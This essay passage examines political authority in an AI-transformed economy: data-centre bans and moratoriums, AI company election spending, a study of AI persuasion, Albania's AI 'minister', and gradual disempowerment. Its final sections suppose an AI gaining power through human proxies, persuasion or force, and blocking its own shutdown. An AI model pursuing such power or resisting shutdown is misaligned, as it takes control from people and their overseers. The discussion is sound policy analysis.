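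Having a vote does not always mean having any authority. In 1958 the board of Nassau County, New York, had 30 votes and needed 16 to pass a measure. Two members had 9 votes each, one had 7, one had 3 and two had 1. Any two of the three largest could reach 16. If only one of them was in favour, the most the others could add gave

9 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 14

The three smallest members together held a sixth of the votes and could never change a result. The lawyer John Banzhaf used the case in the 1960s to show that a member's share of the votes can be a poor measure of its power.

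### Bans and pauses on data centres

American towns and counties have become the most active in using their authority to keep resources from data centres. They can ban construction outright, as AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* explains, but most choose a moratorium, a temporary halt to new applications or approvals. This usually lasts 6 to 12 months, according to *Moratorium Nation*, while officials study the effects and write permanent rules. A few places in Washington state used moratoriums against cryptocurrency mining in 2018, but they remained rare until 2023 and began to spread quickly in 2025.

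Counts of data center moratoriums and bans vary widely. Deseret News (2026) reports 69 active moratoriums and four permanent bans in April 2026. By June, The Information's *The 300-Plus Bans and Moratoriums Threatening the U.S. Data Center Boom* put the total above 300. In August, the National League of Cities listed at least 76 local governments that had tried to adopt a pause or ban, most of them successfully, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). Adhikari's *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (2026) gives the highest figure, 632 jurisdictions in September.

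The League's list is incomplete, because researchers at Georgia Tech found almost 40 moratoriums in Georgia alone. Adhikari's count comes from GatherGov, a company that searches the meeting records of more than 9,000 cities and counties. This count probably misses fewer cases, although GatherGov has a commercial interest in a striking total. The United States has about 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships, so even 632 is only 1.6 percent of them. Many of the rest have never received a proposal.

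The League found only three permanent bans, in Marshall County, Indiana; Monterey Park, California; and St. Charles, Missouri. Pauses are often narrow. Charlotte, North Carolina, adopted a 150-day pause that exempts existing projects. In May 2026, the town board of Lysander, New York, unanimously approved a six-month pause at a meeting attended by more than 350 residents, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud*. The residents opposed a planned 300-megawatt data centre on 120 acres. A pause also improves a town's bargaining position, because the developer loses money while it waits. Some cities bargain without a pause. St. Louis negotiated about $15 million in community benefits in return for a proposed project.

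Local governments do not always have the authority to do what their residents want. Commissioners in Hood County, Texas, twice declined to pause data center applications after lawyers questioned whether they were allowed to, according to Perkins Coie's *The Rack Report* (2026). States have more power, and legislators in fourteen of them proposed pauses in 2026. CRE Daily's *Fourteen States Debate Data Center Bans Amid Local Pushback* reports that New York's legislature passed a one-year halt for projects above 20 megawatts, pending an environmental review. A moratorium began there in July, and Texas paused new grid connections in August. Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026) reports that most governors and state legislators have hesitated to follow New York, although most states now have local pauses.

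Like the Texas pause, a local moratorium sets nothing aside for households unless a lasting rule follows it.

### Why residents object

In March 2026, 71 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area, including 48 percent who were strongly opposed, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. Only 53 percent opposed a local nuclear power plant. Majorities of every party opposed the data centres, although strong opposition was more common among Democrats (56 percent) than Republicans (39 percent).

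Gallup asked opponents for their reasons in a separate survey in April. Half mentioned excessive use of resources, including 18 percent who named water and 18 percent who named energy. Another 15 percent mentioned higher utility bills, a figure Noah Smith quotes in *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*. Since about 71 percent of Americans are opposed, roughly 13 percent of all adults object because of water and a similar share because of energy.

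The answers show that many people see data centres as competitors for resources they need. Their priorities don't closely match the size of the threat, because operators can replace cooling water much more easily than electricity. Other opponents worry about noise, traffic or AI itself. Among supporters, 55 percent mentioned jobs.

Public opinion has turned quickly against data centres. Smith cites polls for Heatmap News in which 43 percent supported a nearby data centre and 42 percent opposed it in August 2025. By mid-2026, 21 percent supported it and 71 percent opposed it. Some local leaders who backed data centres have faced recall elections.

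### Company money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors are also trying to influence who holds office. Leading the Future, a political group whose funders include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. It wants a national framework for AI to replace separate state laws, which would move authority from the states to the federal government. Its first declared target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. By February 2026, Meta had put about $65 million into groups that support candidates in state elections. That month Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation.

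Together these sums come to $210 million, about 0.03 percent of the $700 billion that companies were expected to spend on American data centres in 2026. The companies could afford far more. But a campaign donor can't outbid residents for authority as directly as a developer can outbid them for land, because the money pays for advertisements and each resident still has one vote. The spending also comes from opposing sides, so it shows that people who own or fund AI companies are competing over the rules, not that AI systems are seeking power.

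### How persuasive AI is

Voters could keep their votes and still lose influence if someone else could reliably change their minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how well AI persuades people, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with a person or an AI system, usually for about 14 minutes, without being told which, and rated the proposal again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

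The human persuaders had strong incentives, and the best could win £1,000. They included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the policy issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Later, 43 of the debaters trained for eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
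|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The advantage came mainly from speed. The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and took under a second to write, while the debaters wrote 54 words in 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made fewer factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could rarely tell them apart.

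In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a non-political chat, talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading matters less for a campaign that reaches people just before they vote.

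The experiments did not measure votes, and a two-point change in agreement is not the same as two percent of an election. Participants were paid to talk to a stranger, whereas a real campaign would struggle to get 14 minutes from an uninterested voter. Friends and trusted doctors might also be more persuasive than strangers, and people might be more persuasive face to face than when typing. But people who use a chatbot every day could hear its arguments many times.

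Persuasive AI could increase the influence of wealthy campaigns, or help small groups that can't afford canvassers. The companies that build the models could also gain influence over both sides, because they decide which positions their models will argue for.

### What AI can hold in its own name

AI has almost no formal authority. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister responsible for public procurement. Diella had started as an assistant on the government's website for online services. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so legal authority remained with a person. Officials also control the system's practical influence, because they decide which tenders it evaluates, which criteria it uses and whether to follow its advice. In December 2025, prosecutors placed two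 senior officials of the agency that had developed Diella under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders.

The American states of Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws between 2022 and 2024 that rule out legal personhood for AI. Under these laws, an AI cannot own property, sign contracts or go to court in its own name, but it can manage property for a company, which is a legal person. Delaware, where many American companies are registered, requires directors to be human, but a director who signs whatever an AI recommends still meets that requirement.

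*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a form of corporation for AI agents, called an A-corp. It answers the objection that A-corps would speed up people's loss of power by saying that governments could tax the A-corps' assets and redistribute the money. This would work only as long as people still control tax law.

### Why governments need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of governments without any AI trying to seize it. People influence a state openly by voting, but also because it depends on them for work, taxes and service in the army and police. The second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no state has ever been able to do without people.

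AI could make governments less dependent on people. If AI companies paid most taxes, governments would have less reason to keep workers healthy and educated. If machines replaced soldiers and police, there would be no human officers to refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and surveillance could stop protests before they grew. If AI drafted and interpreted most laws, even officials might no longer understand the rules they applied.

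Each change could look like an improvement, since a state might have less crime and better services even as elections mattered less and less. Competition would also push governments to replace human administrators and soldiers, because a state that kept them might fall behind its rivals. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar outcome, in which people keep their voting rights and formal authority but real power has moved elsewhere. Like the smallest members of the Nassau County board, they could vote without being able to change the result.

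Luke Drago, in *The Intelligence Curse*, compares AI to oil. Governments that live on oil money can neglect their people because they don't need to tax them. Drago expects AI to have this effect on a larger scale, because it can replace workers in nearly every job and won't run out. He points out that even if parents always want human teachers, their demand doesn't pay for schools. A government that no longer needs educated workers has less reason to fund schools. As a warning sign, he suggests watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies provided 11.5 percent of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, so most governments still rely mainly on taxes paid by people.

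Some oil states treat their people better than others. Drago discusses Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Autocrats had ruled both countries since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to the threats rulers faced, since those who feared revolt had a reason to spend money on their people. If Eibl and Hertog are right, automated police would be especially dangerous because they could remove that reason too.

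*Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI by the amount of text it processes, overlooks this variation. It falsely says that most citizens of Oman and Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty. It argues more convincingly that timing matters, because a government that still depends on its citizens has a stronger reason to pass a tax for their benefit than a government that doesn't.

### Whether rights can outlast economic need

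Voting rights may outlast the reasons for granting them. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, partly because it was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam. It ended the draft two years later, but 18-year-olds kept the vote. Retired people are a larger example. Most no longer work or serve in the army, but older Americans vote more than younger ones, and politicians rarely dare to cut their benefits. Social Security payments, which go mainly to retired people, take more than a fifth of federal spending.

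These examples show that a group can keep its rights without being economically useful, at least for some decades. They are weaker evidence about a world in which nearly everyone is economically unnecessary. Workers support pensions partly because they have parents and expect to grow old, and the courts, tax offices and police that uphold retired people's rights still need human staff.

Drago accepts that voters in healthy democracies could use their votes to escape the problem, though he doubts that governments are ready. Norway is the usual model, with an oil fund worth more than $300,000 per inhabitant. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil, which suggests that countries should settle how to share the income from AI before that income becomes large. One commenter on the essay series *The Intelligence Curse* objects that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison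 to prove that good institutions explain their different outcomes. The objection is fair, and it also applies to the contrast between Oman and Equatorial Guinea, though that contrast is more informative because the two countries have similar incomes.

Matthew Barnett, commenting on a forum post by Kulveit (2025), asks whether a gradual and peaceful loss of human power would be bad at all. Aristocrats lost influence during the Industrial Revolution, and few people now regret it. Many British aristocrats kept their estates for generations after they lost control of Parliament, but Russian aristocrats lost theirs after the revolution of 1917. Property law protected the former rulers only where the new rulers continued to respect it. The comparison with AI is also limited because the aristocrats' successors were people with the same bodily needs.

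Another reply is that people could stop the process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The bans and pauses on data centres show that voters can interrupt some of that progress while they still have authority, though companies can often build elsewhere.

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, is less hopeful about what voters could achieve once nobody needs their work. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he said that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He expects people without work to have only activism left, and to spend their time demanding a larger share of what AI produces. States that gave in might fall behind states that ignored their citizens.

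Historically, rights have often survived long after the need that produced them was gone, especially when nobody gained much by abolishing them. If AI made the land and energy that people use far more valuable, someone would gain a great deal by abolishing those rights.

### Whether authority decides everything else

Political authority is arguably the most important contested resource, because it determines who owns the others. In Korinek's model, the same technology supports more people if people own the fixed resources and nobody if machines own them. Laws and courts decide who owns those resources, whether a reserved share exists, and whether its owners may sell it. They can also stop well-funded developers, as they did with the Digital Gateway.

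Political authority can only divide resources that already exist. The price cap on PJM's capacity auctions held down bills without adding any power stations. A government can reserve farmland for food, but this does not make the land yield more.

Authority also depends on the resources it divides. A government needs money, electricity and loyal staff to enforce a decision. If AI companies supplied most of these, officials might hesitate to enforce a rule against them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a related danger in using the state to solve economic problems. If most people lived on government payments funded by AI, the government would have more power over them, and they would lose the influence that comes from paying taxes. The researchers call this shifting the burden, because people's protection would then depend on the government continuing to act in their interest.

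Reserved shares and dividends carry this risk to different degrees. A government can cut an annual payment in its next budget. Taking away land or energy rights that people own outright would usually mean changing the law or winning in court, which gives the owners more time and more places to resist. Neither protects people from a government that ignores its own courts.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest several ways to preserve people's influence, including human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI ownership of assets and higher taxes on income from AI. They regard limits on AI's influence as mostly temporary, because the more wealth a limit prevents, the more companies and governments gain by evading it. They also expect such limits to work poorly unless most countries adopt them.

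Political authority is decisive in disputes among people over human-run AI, as long as courts and officials can enforce their decisions and companies can't move elsewhere to avoid them. It is less decisive when a resource is physically scarce or when someone can defy the decision.

### Whether an AI would need authority

Running AI today requires permits, electricity and property, which its owners obtain in their own names. If an AI system recommends building in a particular county, the company decides whether to apply for a permit, which the county can then approve or refuse. Political authority therefore limits how far human-run AI can expand, even though the AI has no such authority.

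It can be hard to tell when authority has moved from the owners to the AI, because the names on the documents stay the same. A practical test is whether the outcome would change if the owner gave the opposite order. If an official can reject an AI's choice of contractor and the contract then goes to someone else, the official still has authority. The official has authority in name only if nobody can check the recommendation in time, or if the system carries it out anyway. How often people overrule an AI isn't enough to show who has authority, since people who rarely do so may agree with it, trust it too much or be unable to stop it.

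A concentration of power in AI companies would be a different danger from AI taking power for itself. A few people could use AI to control everyone else, but antitrust law, taxes or elections might restrain them. If AI took power for itself, the companies' owners would have lost control too, so rules aimed at them would do little. The first danger can lead to the second if owners use AI to escape public control and then leave more and more decisions to it.

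A self-sustaining AI would have some use for lawful authority. Recognised property rights would let it buy land and energy without a fight, and a veto over new laws would protect what it had bought. But it would also have substitutes for lawful authority that today's companies lack. It could work through people who owned property on its behalf, persuade voters and officials, or use force to defend what it had taken. If it were strong enough to repel the police, it would not need legal permission and could ignore orders, so people would depend on its goals or on some means of stopping it.

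People and such an AI could share some kinds of authority. They could divide territory, with people governing cities and farmland and the AI governing a desert or an orbit, and give each side a veto over changes to the boundary. The power to shut the AI down is harder to share. If a shutdown needed the AI's consent, the AI could block it, and if people could act alone, the AI's continued operation would depend on them. An agreement could limit when people were allowed to use that power, but it could not give both sides the final decision.
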